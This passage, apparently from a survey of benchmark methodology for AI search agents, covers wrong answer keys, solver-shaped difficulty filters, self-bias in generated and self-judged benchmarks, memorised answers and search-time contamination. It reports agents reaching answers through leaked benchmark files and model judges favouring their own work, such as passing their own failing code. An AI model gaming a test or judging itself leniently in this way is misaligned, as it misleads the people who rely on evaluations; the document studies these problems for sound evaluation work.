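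Models can share the same mistake, so their agreement is limited evidence that an answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question about an image incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. The figure fell to 26–27% after scrambling which questions were paired. If three models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should check the key before anyone changes it.

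Model-run checks also make mistakes. In *RARE* (2026), researchers reviewed 120 rejected and 120 accepted items from each of two automatic filters. They judged 51 and 59 of the rejected items sound, so nearly half of these rejections were mistakes. They also found faults in 8 and 12 of the accepted items. The benchmark's developers accept the loss of sound questions because they consider a flawed question worse than a missing one. That is sensible if there are plenty of spare questions, but a later difficulty filter would still increase the share of faulty questions among those that remain.

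Human review is therefore most useful after the difficulty filter, on the questions that no solver answered. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, the original question writers rechecked the questions in this group. In the 1,000-question example, a developer would see all 50 wrong keys by reviewing only the 240 remaining questions. Reviewers still need enough expertise to recognise a fault. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible stored answers, even though experts had written the questions.

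### A benchmark shaped by its solver

Keeping only the questions that a solver fails also makes the benchmark overrepresent that solver's weaknesses, even if every answer is corrected.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 sound questions, of which half require comparing dates and half require reading tables. The solver answers 90% of the date questions and 50% of the table questions correctly. If the developer keeps only the questions it gets wrong, 50 date questions and 250 table questions remain, so table questions rise from half of the test to five-sixths.

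Suppose two new agents both score 70% on the original set. One has the same strengths as the solver, and the other answers 50% of date questions and 90% of table questions correctly. If their mistakes within each type are unrelated to the solver's, the first scores about 57% on the filtered set and the second about 83%. A developer would see a gap of about 27 points between agents that did equally well on the original set. The gap will be wider if the first agent also tends to fail the same individual questions as the solver, as related models often do.

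The solver used for filtering is at the greatest disadvantage, because the developer has removed every question it answered correctly. It may still get a few right on another run, since some of its failures were bad luck. Two of the four models used to filter *KMMMU* were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it would be unfair to compare either of them on the finished test with a model that wasn't used for filtering.

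SAGE's measure of difficulty also depends on its solver and search tool. Of the first versions of questions that failed for being too easy, 35% did so because one document contained several of the facts the agent was supposed to find separately, and 21% because a single query returned several of the necessary documents. Another search engine might rank those documents differently, so a question that takes five searches with SAGE's tool could take two with another.

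Developers can reduce this effect by using several unrelated solvers and dropping a question only if most of them answer it reliably. They can also leave those solvers out of the published ranking. To check whether filtering changes how agents rank, they can set aside a random sample of sound questions beforehand, then run new agents on both the sample and the filtered set.

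## Why a generated benchmark favours the model that wrote it

Difficulty filtering puts the solver at a disadvantage, but the model that generates the questions usually does better on them than its results elsewhere would predict. Researchers call this advantage self-bias. It matters most when a developer has a leading model write a benchmark and then uses that benchmark to rank the model against its rivals.

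### Measuring the advantage

A high score on its own benchmark does not show that a model has an unfair advantage, because the questions may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for this by comparing the model with a group of reference models. They divide its score by the group's average, first on the benchmark it generated and then on a human-made benchmark in the same subject. Self-bias is the difference:

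self-bias = (model's score ÷ reference average, own benchmark) − (model's score ÷ reference average, human-made benchmark)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 0.70. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14. On the human-made benchmark, the model scores 0.60 and the reference models also average 0.60, so the ratio is 1.00. The self-bias is 0.14. The model scores 20 points higher on its own benchmark than on the human-made one, but the reference models score 10 points higher too, so only the remaining 10 points count as self-bias.

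Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generate benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and tested every model on every benchmark. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 70%, this would add about seven points to a model's score on its own mathematics benchmark and about four points on its own language understanding benchmark.

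The formula assumes that the human-made benchmark is fair to every model. If a model saw those questions in training, its score on them will be too high, making its self-bias look too small and the self-bias of models that did not see them look too large. A statistical test flagged two of the seven models for this contamination in mathematics and four in language understanding, so the averages are more trustworthy than any one model's figure.

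### Wrong answers, favoured subjects and familiar wording

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by having each model supply only one part of a benchmark. To measure the effect of wrong labels (incorrect answers in the key), they kept the human-written questions and had the model write the answer key. To measure the effect of style, they had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the original key. To measure the effect of question domain, meaning the subjects a model chooses to ask about, they had another model reword and answer the model's own questions.

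| Cause | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

Each share is a percentage of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics, that sum is 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so the effects overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide.

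The domain test needed human annotators, but hiring them for every setting was impractical, so it used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Mistakes by o3-mini could have affected the result, especially if a related model such as GPT-4o makes the same ones. The wrong-label figure does not have this problem, because it comes from human-written questions that already had human answers.

A wrong answer in the answer key normally lowers every model's score, but it can raise the score of the model that wrote the key if that model repeats the mistake during the test. Suppose that, on each of a set of hard questions, a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. If it writes the key and later takes the test, its answer matches the key when it is right both times (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%) or wrong both times (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), so it scores 58%. A better model that gives the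 right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise scores only 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). With a correct key, the scores would have been 30% and 90%.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Averaged over a group of models, the expected score is never lower when each model marks itself against its own answers than when the answers come from a randomly chosen member of the group.

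The question about the lift firm could produce the same result. The generator stored Mill Court as the answer and overlooked Quay House, which is also correct. If the same model later took the test, it might well overlook Quay House again and get the mark, while an agent that found Quay House first would lose it.

### Pooling several generators

Yuan and colleagues' fix, Silencer, uses several generators and addresses each cause separately. Generators often start by listing topics and other attributes that their questions should cover. In Silencer, each generator receives all the lists and merges the best entries into its own, so the choice of subjects depends less on any one generator. The generators then reword one another's questions. To correct the labels, each generator reads every generator's answer and reasoning before choosing the answer to store.

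Finally, Silencer combines the benchmarks into one. It starts with an equal share of questions from each benchmark and scores every model on the combined set. It then gives a larger share to any benchmark whose scores agree closely with the combined scores, rescores the models, and repeats this until the shares settle. This is meant to reduce the number of questions from benchmarks with strong self-bias, since their scores should differ from the others.

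The table shows the results of each stage with one generation method. The correlation measures how closely models' scores on the generated benchmark follow their scores on a human-made one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Stage | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation | Self-bias, language | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmarks | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Subjects, wording and labels repaired | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
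| Repaired and pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Repaired and pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two generation methods, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement in the table came from pooling, as expected when each model in a pool of seven writes only about a seventh of the questions. Weighting helped less. With three generators, self-bias was 0.031 with equal shares and 0.030 with weighted ones, and with seven it was 0.008 and 0.005. A developer who takes the same number of questions from each of several models would get nearly all the benefit.

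Pooling spreads the wrong answers across the generators but removes few of them. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the stored answers correct before the label repair and 89.2% afterwards. Pooling also doesn't help when all the generators make the same mistake. A model outside the pool may still be at a small disadvantage, because it wrote none of the questions while every model in the pool wrote some.

### Separating writing from judging

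Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a model has to judge the responses. Developers sometimes use the same model to write the test and judge the responses. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) from Google and ETH Zurich measured the effects of each role separately. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation, mainly into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

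The first setting isolated the effect of writing the texts. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three models translated them, and MetricX-QE, a separate program that rates translation quality, scored the translations. The second setting isolated the effect of judging. People had written the texts, and each model scored the translations. In the third setting, the same model wrote the texts and scored the translations.

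They converted the scores into ranks from 1 (best) to 3. A model's self-bias here is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means its own test favours it. The figures are averages over the four languages.

| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
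| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When one model did both jobs, each of the three models ranked itself first. They can't all be the best translator, so anyone who used one model's test to choose between them could easily pick the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound, but only Claude's results show the pattern this would predict. All three models showed more self-bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less than when they only judged. The judging test used different texts, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others, but the comparison suggests that judging contributes at least as much to self-bias as writing.

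To find out why writing a benchmark gives a model an advantage, Xu and colleagues measured how similar each model's texts were to one another. For each text, they found the five others with the most similar sequences of characters and averaged the similarity scores. In Bemba, Claude's texts averaged 38.6 when compared with each other and no more than 36.4 when compared with another model's texts, even though Claude's texts covered different topics. The other two models' texts were also most similar to texts by the same model.

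All three models also used a smaller proportion of distinct words than human writers did, and some of their texts broke down into repetition. About 22% of Gemini's texts had at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One Aymara text by Gemini about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini translated the repetition as "various other activities", which is probably what the text was meant to convey. Gemini repaired its own broken texts somewhat more often than the other models did, which would raise its score on a test that contained them.

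More varied texts reduced the bias but did not reliably remove it. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most similar of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least similar. When the separate program was the judge, self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude (−0.21 to 0.05). When each model judged its own test, the improvement was smaller for Claude (−0.69 to −0.60) and too small to be reliable for GPT-4.1 (−0.28 to −0.27).

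The models know these languages poorly, whereas most search benchmarks are in English or Chinese. In translation from Chinese to English, every average score was between 5.5 and 6 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the top score, but by tiny margins. Self-bias may be weak in languages the models know well, or the test may have been too easy to reveal it.

A check on open-ended chat questions partly supports both readings. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as close to zero, which was true for Gemini and Claude. But GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21 in both languages, nearly the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, so a developer can't assume that writing a benchmark in English prevents self-bias.

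### How self-bias could reach search agents

Neither study tested search agents. Yuan and colleagues used exam-style questions, and Xu and colleagues used translation and chat. Whether their results apply to search depends on how a developer builds and marks the benchmark.

A generated benchmark is most likely to favour the model that wrote it through wrong answers that the model gives again when tested. An agent can look up a fact that it remembers wrongly, but it may still misread a page in the way the generator did or accept the first candidate that seems to fit. Checking the questions with a solver based on the same model, as SAGE does, can make this worse. A wrong answer passes that check only if the model repeats its mistake, so the wrong answers that remain are the ones that will favour the model later.

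The problem is much smaller when ordinary code computes the answers from the records, as in the Era by Eon benchmark. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand first-person video, also uses rules to derive the answers from existing annotations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, writes the questions, but only by filling in fixed templates. Gemini and three other solvers then try the questions without seeing the video. The developers remove any question that Gemini and at least one other solver answer correctly, which eliminates some questions that Gemini could have guessed.

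Familiar wording could help an agent understand a question and choose better search terms. A study of search engines offers some evidence. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) used a test with 51 real queries, 18 queries written by GPT-4 and 13 written by T5, an older model. They report that search systems built on GPT models did relatively well on the GPT-4 queries. But their statistical analysis estimates only how those systems are affected when GPT-4 judges which passages are relevant, not when it writes the queries. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-based systems gained an extra 0.032 on one measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, and no reliable amount on another.

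Earlier work found even less bias. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports little or none towards systems based on the model that generated the test, and *SynDL* (2024) found that GPT-based systems did not rank higher when GPT-4 judged relevance. Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that generated data distort absolute scores more than they distort comparisons between systems. All three studies tested how well systems rank passages. A search agent writes its own queries and interprets what it reads, so it has more opportunities to benefit from familiar wording.

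In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that search once and then write an answer. They ranked the systems on questions GPT-4o wrote about four document collections, then compared these rankings with those from human-written questions. The rankings mostly agreed when the systems differed only in how many passages they retrieved and how strictly they filtered them. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, agreement was inconsistent, and some rankings were partly reversed. Self-bias would produce this pattern, and van Elburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o. However, the generated questions were also simpler and more specific than the human ones, which could also explain the disagreement, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

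*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and judged one another's answers. For questions about current events, every model received web results from the same search service. Excluding the marks models gave themselves, they scored on average only 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions, on a ten-point scale. Individual results varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions, and Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 points lower.

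This suggests that writing the questions alone gives little advantage on average, but it does not rule out a larger one in an ordinary search benchmark. The questions had no answer key, so wrong stored answers, which caused most of the self-bias in Silencer, could not have any effect. Several models also wrote the same questions, which weakens the comparison between a model's own questions and everyone else's. Only 35 of the 77 current-events questions had a definite answer that depended on live information.

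### When the same model is the judge

In a search benchmark with short answers, the judge usually only has to decide whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one, which limits favouritism but does not rule it out. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether responses met requirements that a program could verify. When the requirements were simple rules such as "no commas", the case closer to matching a name or date to an answer key, most models showed only a slight preference for their own output. When they had to decide whether code would pass a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing if it had written the code itself as if an unrelated model had, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

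Judges have more freedom when they score long research reports, and their scores are harder to interpret. *Play Favorites* (2025) notes that a model may give its own work high marks because the work really is better. Having other models judge the same work helps to check this, but some judges are more generous overall. In *MiroEval*, replacing GPT judges with Gemini judges raised the overall scores of six research systems by 13 to 17 points out of 100 without changing their order.

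*GAUGE* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. To account for one judge being more generous overall, it measures how much higher a Claude judge's ratings are than a GPT judge's, both for Claude agents and for other agents. This gap was 0.75 points larger for the Claude agents on a seven-point scale, though the two judges still ranked the agents in almost the same order.

Studies of web research that don't make this correction disagree about whether judges favour their own model family. In *Caesar* (2026), judges from the Gemini and Claude families gave their own family's full-length answers higher marks than the other judges did, but the test had only five tasks. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), three models scored the same 120 reports. Gemini and GPT scored their own families 3.4 and 2.5 points lower than the other judges did, while Grok scored its own family 1.6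 points higher. Some of these differences could reflect how strict each judge is in general.

Changing the model that judges a benchmark can change which model ranks first. In *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants anticipate what users need, GPT-5.4 plans the conversations, plays the user and judges the replies. GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5 ranked first when Claude or Kimi judged the same replies. This comparison tests only the effect of the judge, because GPT-5.4 had still written the conversations and the marking criteria.

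A direct test for search agents would apply Silencer's formula to them. Several models would each build a search benchmark from the same seed data. Agents based on those models would then take all of these benchmarks and a human-made one, using the same search tool. A program would mark the answers, so any remaining advantage for a model on its own benchmark would have to come from the questions and the answer keys. None of the studies above ran this test.

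Without such a test, the simplest precaution is to leave the generator and closely related models out of the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order, so a generated benchmark can still be useful for comparing models that did not help write it. If the generator has to be included, a developer can pool questions from several models and report each model's score without the questions it wrote.

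## Questions that models can answer from memory

A search benchmark can fail to test search, even with realistic questions and a perfect answer key, because an agent may already know the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training search agents, describes two agents with equal accuracy. One searches and answers from what it finds, while the other ignores its search tool and answers from memory. They get the same score, but only the first will cope with questions about facts it never learned.

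On some older question sets, search now improves models' accuracy very little. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 204 HotpotQA questions. The model answered 94.6% correctly with search tools and 89.7% without them.

### Why a model may already know the answer

Many generators start from Wikipedia, which is also in language models' training data. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes a pipeline that links Wikipedia entries into a tree, makes the facts about each one vaguer, and has a model turn them into a question. Vague clues make a page harder to find, but a model that learned the page in training can still recognise it. A model that recognises *The Emoji Movie* from Thakur and colleagues' clues has little left to search for except the running time. The InfoAgent pipeline then drops any question that OpenAI's o3 never solves. This helps to show that the remaining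 questions have answers, but it doesn't remove those that o3 can answer from memory.

A generator may also choose facts that it remembers. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 search the web for facts from 2026 and write 800 questions about them. The questions could include older facts as clues, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged which of these were too well known. In a closed-book test of 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came second, with 6.3% on the English questions and 10.3% on the Chinese ones. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.8% and 3.5%. The older model may have scored higher because it guesses more readily, but one would also expect this result if it had picked clues it could already connect.

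A model may answer a question correctly without searching because the test item was in its training data, or because it can infer the answer from general knowledge. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) had GPT-5.1 write questions about recent news, including one about which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers in September 2025. Many leading models named the CIA without searching, and the researchers concluded that the models had inferred the answer from the agency's history of covert operations.

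A model may answer a question from memory because it has memorised that question or because it knows the underlying facts. Replacing a leaked question solves the first problem, but if the model knows the facts, a new question about them will be just as easy. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that DeepSeek answered 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B. The paper treats this as a sign that the benchmarks overlap with DeepSeek's training data, but a model that knew more about the world would produce the same gap.

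Altering a benchmark's questions gives only partial evidence of whether a model has memorised them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and altered 43 of them, for example by rewording them or removing a clue. In a single closed-book run, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 42 of the 80 (52.5%), including at least five altered questions, since only 37 had their original wording. But all but one of the altered questions kept their original answer, so a memorised answer could still have helped. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish memorisation of the questions from knowledge and inference.

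### Three tests of whether agents really search

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, reports three diagnostic tests of whether agents discover answers by searching or mostly confirm what they already suspect.

The first test was closed-book and covered six models on four benchmarks. A question counted as answered if any of four attempts was correct. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, and the highest on BrowseComp was 44.5%, by MiniMax M2.5. That model's average accuracy per attempt could be as low as about 11%, if only one of the four attempts succeeded on each question it answered. But BrowseComp answers are specific names and facts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such scores.

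For the second test, the researchers took the fixed corpus of BrowseComp-Plus and removed every document that supported an answer. They kept irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Agents could search as usual but could not find the evidence. All six agents scored lower than they had with no search tool.

| Model | Closed-book | Searching without the evidence |
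|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The third test traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model, in more than half of the queries, this information came from the model's own reasoning, not from anything it had retrieved, and that share rose above 60% later in the session.

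The researchers call the overall pattern Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence. They say agents guess from memory, search to confirm the guess, and fail when they find no confirmation.

### Reliance on memory, distraction or refusal

Agents that relied entirely on memory would have ignored the useless documents and still scored 26.1%. The fall to 6.2% therefore shows that searching changed the agents' answers, but it doesn't show why. The agents may have dropped correct guesses because they found no support for them, as the researchers suggest. The hard negatives may also have led them to wrong answers, or they may have declined to answer, which many users would prefer to an unsupported guess.

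The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed both would score lower under the search prompt than under the closed-book one when it found no evidence, even with the same memory.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) hid the Wikipedia passages that answered 557 questions, then counted refusals, wrong answers and correct answers from memory separately. On the 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Qwen3-8B answered 79.0% wrong and 4.3% correctly from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 52.9% wrong and 41.6% correctly from memory. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers contained a phrase copied from an irrelevant passage, which is clear evidence that these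 passages distracted the agents.

When a message that the search had found nothing reliable replaced the irrelevant passages, two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to answer in 83.7% of cases, up from 24.4%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed and kept answering from memory. Removing evidence can therefore show that it was distracting one model and that another was relying on memory.

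In the same study, when Chandradevan and colleagues prompted Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" if it lacked evidence, its correct answers from memory on the Natural Questions set fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. The different prompts in the LiveBrowseComp tests could therefore account for a good part of the fall in those tests.

Other studies differ on how often agents refuse to answer when evidence is missing. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), an ordinary search agent refused 76.7% of questions and answered 12.8% incorrectly after the supporting passages were removed. In *EchoSpec* (2026), deleting the main evidence raised agents' refusal rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

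When search results are bad, agents seem more likely to keep familiar facts than obscure ones. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) found that agents answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from memory even when every document they retrieved was false. A BrowseComp answer that a model produces in one attempt out of four is probably a weaker guess, so the agent has less reason to keep it. To find out how much of the fall comes from each cause, researchers would need to use the same prompt in both conditions, repeat the test without the hard negatives, and count refusals separately.

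### Where search terms come from

The third test and the search-log study seem to conflict because they measure different things. The LiveBrowseComp test labels a whole query by the origin of its key information. In the search-log study, Ning and colleagues looked only at the words that were not in the previous query, and found that 54% of them appeared, letter for letter, somewhere in the text retrieved so far.

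Suppose an agent working on the bread question thinks of bread before any page has mentioned it, and searches for "bread science". The results mention baking and ritual, so it next searches for "bread baking ritual". The second query scores 100% on the log measure because both new words come from the results. The LiveBrowseComp test would probably label the same query as the model's own, because the key idea, bread, first appeared in the model's reasoning. Both majorities could therefore be true of the same session.

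The 54% also averages very different kinds of queries. A query that adds no new words counts as zero, and near-repeats of the previous query averaged only 21%, compared with 78% for queries that narrowed it. But some matches are coincidences, because retrieved pages contain many ordinary words. Ning and colleagues could not see the agents' reasoning, and they caution that a match does not show that the page prompted the query.

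A query based on the model's own idea doesn't show that it knew the answer either. The agent in the bread example also tried rice and fermented drinks, so it may have been guessing and checking, which is a reasonable way to search. Its ideas may also have come partly from what it had already read in the session. *AgentIR* points out that an agent's reasoning draws on both its memory and earlier results.

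In the same sessions, when agents retrieved a document that supported the answer, they used its evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Some of those documents may have repeated what the agent already knew, but the low rate suggests that agents often overlook what they find.

### A benchmark of recent, obscure facts

The LiveBrowseComp developers then built a benchmark of 335 questions that models should not be able to answer from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. People wrote the questions, starting from dated entries in six sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.

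Recent facts can still be famous, so the developers also chose obscure ones. They favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. For news, a language model scored each article on its audience, the fame of those involved and its impact on society. The developers kept articles that scored between junk pages and global headlines, which reduced about 459,000 articles to 1,000. They also removed facts that might soon change, such as league standings.

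Other people then checked every question. They visited the cited pages, looked for rival answers, and searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones. The developers dropped a question if the checkers could replace all of its recent pages or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

The answer to a question can be old as long as one of the clues is recent. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and leads to a similar flaw in an email marketing tool. It asks for the year of the older flaw, which was 2020. A model could guess that year, but without searching it would have trouble identifying the tool.

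The filters worked, as every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search tools, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The developers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points. Nine of the 11 models fall within that range, but in the developers' results the drop varies from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

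The developers had people attempt both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp to check that the new questions were not simply harder. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar times. Agents finished some BrowseComp questions after very few searches, which would be expected if they already suspected the answer. These short sessions largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

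This is good evidence that memory raises BrowseComp scores, but memory may not explain the whole drop. If it did, the models that can answer the most BrowseComp questions from memory should lose the most. MiniMax M2.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM 5.1 closed-book, yet it lost 32.4 points and GLM 5.1 lost 34.1. All the agents also used the same search service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly.

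The change in rankings is also smaller than the developers suggest. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was still 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, although the developers conclude that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the top three models on both benchmarks, though DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. With 335 questions, each score has a standard error of up to about three points, so some of the smaller changes could be chance.

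### What freshness costs

Facts that were less than 90 days old in May 2026 are more than six months old by December, and models trained since then may have learned them. A fresh-fact benchmark therefore needs new questions as well as updated answers. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), annotators recheck the answers to FreshQA, a fixed set of questions, every week. But Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA without searching, and 46.8% of the questions whose answers change fastest. Many of those answers change slowly or predictably.

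Renewing a benchmark's questions takes money, computing time and labour. Zhang and colleagues plan to release new LiveNewsBench questions every quarter, at an estimated $700 per release. Wang and colleagues used about 40,000 hours of GPU time to build EvoBrowseComp and plan to update it once a year, partly because suitable new facts are scarce. The LiveBrowseComp developers acknowledge that relying on human annotators makes the benchmark hard to scale. Scores on each new set also can't be compared with earlier scores unless someone retests the older models.

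New facts are also harder to verify, because fewer sources confirm them and rumours spread quickly. In a human review of 400 EvoBrowseComp questions, 87.8% passed every check. For LiveNewsBench, an annotator rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed all automatic checks.

Avoiding questions that models can answer from memory can also push a benchmark toward obscure subjects. One sample LiveBrowseComp question asks for the title of an eight-minute film, *Where do I go from Here?*, which few people are likely to look for. Better-known events are closer to what people ask about but easier to guess. LiveNewsBench uses major news stories, and models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of its human-checked questions correctly without searching. An agent that scores low on obscure recent facts struggles to find unfamiliar information, but it may still do well for users who mostly ask about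 older or better-known things, where it may only need to confirm a remembered answer with a source.

### Closed-book filters for generated benchmarks

Adding a closed-book test before publication lets developers of agent-built benchmarks remove questions that models can answer from memory. In *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on algorithmic trading, a solver without tools first attempts each generated question, and the pipeline discards those it gets right. A solver with tools then attempts the rest. The pipeline keeps the questions this solver gets right and sends the others to a person for review. The two steps separately check that a question needs tools and that its answer can be found.

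Different models can answer different questions from memory, so it is better to test with several. *RECON* (2026), a test of how agents reason over long case files, had three models from two families attempt 1,604 questions closed-book and flagged any that at least two models answered correctly. A search benchmark should include the generator among these models, since it may have chosen facts it can recall. The prompt should also encourage guessing, because a model may decline a question it could have answered correctly.

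The models used for closed-book filtering will score low on a later closed-book test because the developers removed the questions those models could answer. *RECON* warns against treating such a score as an independent baseline. Like a difficulty filter, a closed-book filter can raise the share of wrong answer keys among the remaining questions.

Future models may also be able to answer questions that pass the filter. The models that BrowseComp's makers tried before its release in 2025 could not solve its questions. By May 2026, several models could answer a fifth or more of them in four attempts without searching. In July, Rousseau and colleagues still described the BrowseComp-Plus documents as too recent for current models to know. The 52.5% result for GPT-6.1 Sol came the next month.

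A developer has to repeat the closed-book test with each generation of models. Wang and colleagues plan to run it every year and remove any question that most leading models answer correctly. Between updates, publishing each agent's closed-book score beside its search score would show how much of the result could have come from memory. Even fictional worlds and invented company records avoid the problem only until their documents or questions enter training data.

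## Answers that agents find on the web during the test

A search agent that doesn't know an answer may find it during the test in a copy of the benchmark on the live web. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Developers usually publish their questions and answer keys so that others can run the same test, and people then repost them or discuss them in papers and forums. Unlike contamination from training data, search-time contamination can help a model that finished training before anyone wrote the questions.

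### Finding the source or finding the test

Search agents are supposed to find answers, so a page that contains the answer isn't necessarily a leak. One ORBIT question asks for the running time of *The Emoji Movie* without naming the film. An agent can solve it by working out the title and reading "86 minutes" on a page about the film, but it skips that work if it finds the ORBIT data file, which lists the question with its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) counts a retrieved page as contamination if it contains clues to the answer because it derives from the test itself. A simple way to check is to ask whether the page would exist if nobody had made the benchmark.

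Contamination is harder to distinguish from legitimate research when a generator writes questions from public pages. If it copies a distinctive phrase from a page into a question, a program that searches for the test's text will flag the page the agent is supposed to find. PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions based on abstracts in the medical database PubMed, is an example. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 PubMedQA questions to Valyu, a commercial agent that can search PubMed. Their appendix lists 65 as contaminated, though their main text gives 78%. But PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract with the question, so an agent that finds the abstract has mostly found what the original test provides. It gains an unfair advantage only if it also reads a conclusion that states the answer outright.

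It is also unclear whether published exam questions count as leaks. MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams, and revision websites print many of these with their answers. A revision page that is older than MedQA doesn't derive from it, so under Han and colleagues' definition it isn't a leak. Wang and colleagues count it as one because it contains both the question and the answer. Their choice makes sense for a test of medical reasoning, since an agent can skip the reasoning by copying the answer from a page of any age. A developer who generates search questions can avoid the problem by leaving quiz and revision pages out of the seed data.

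### Copies on Hugging Face

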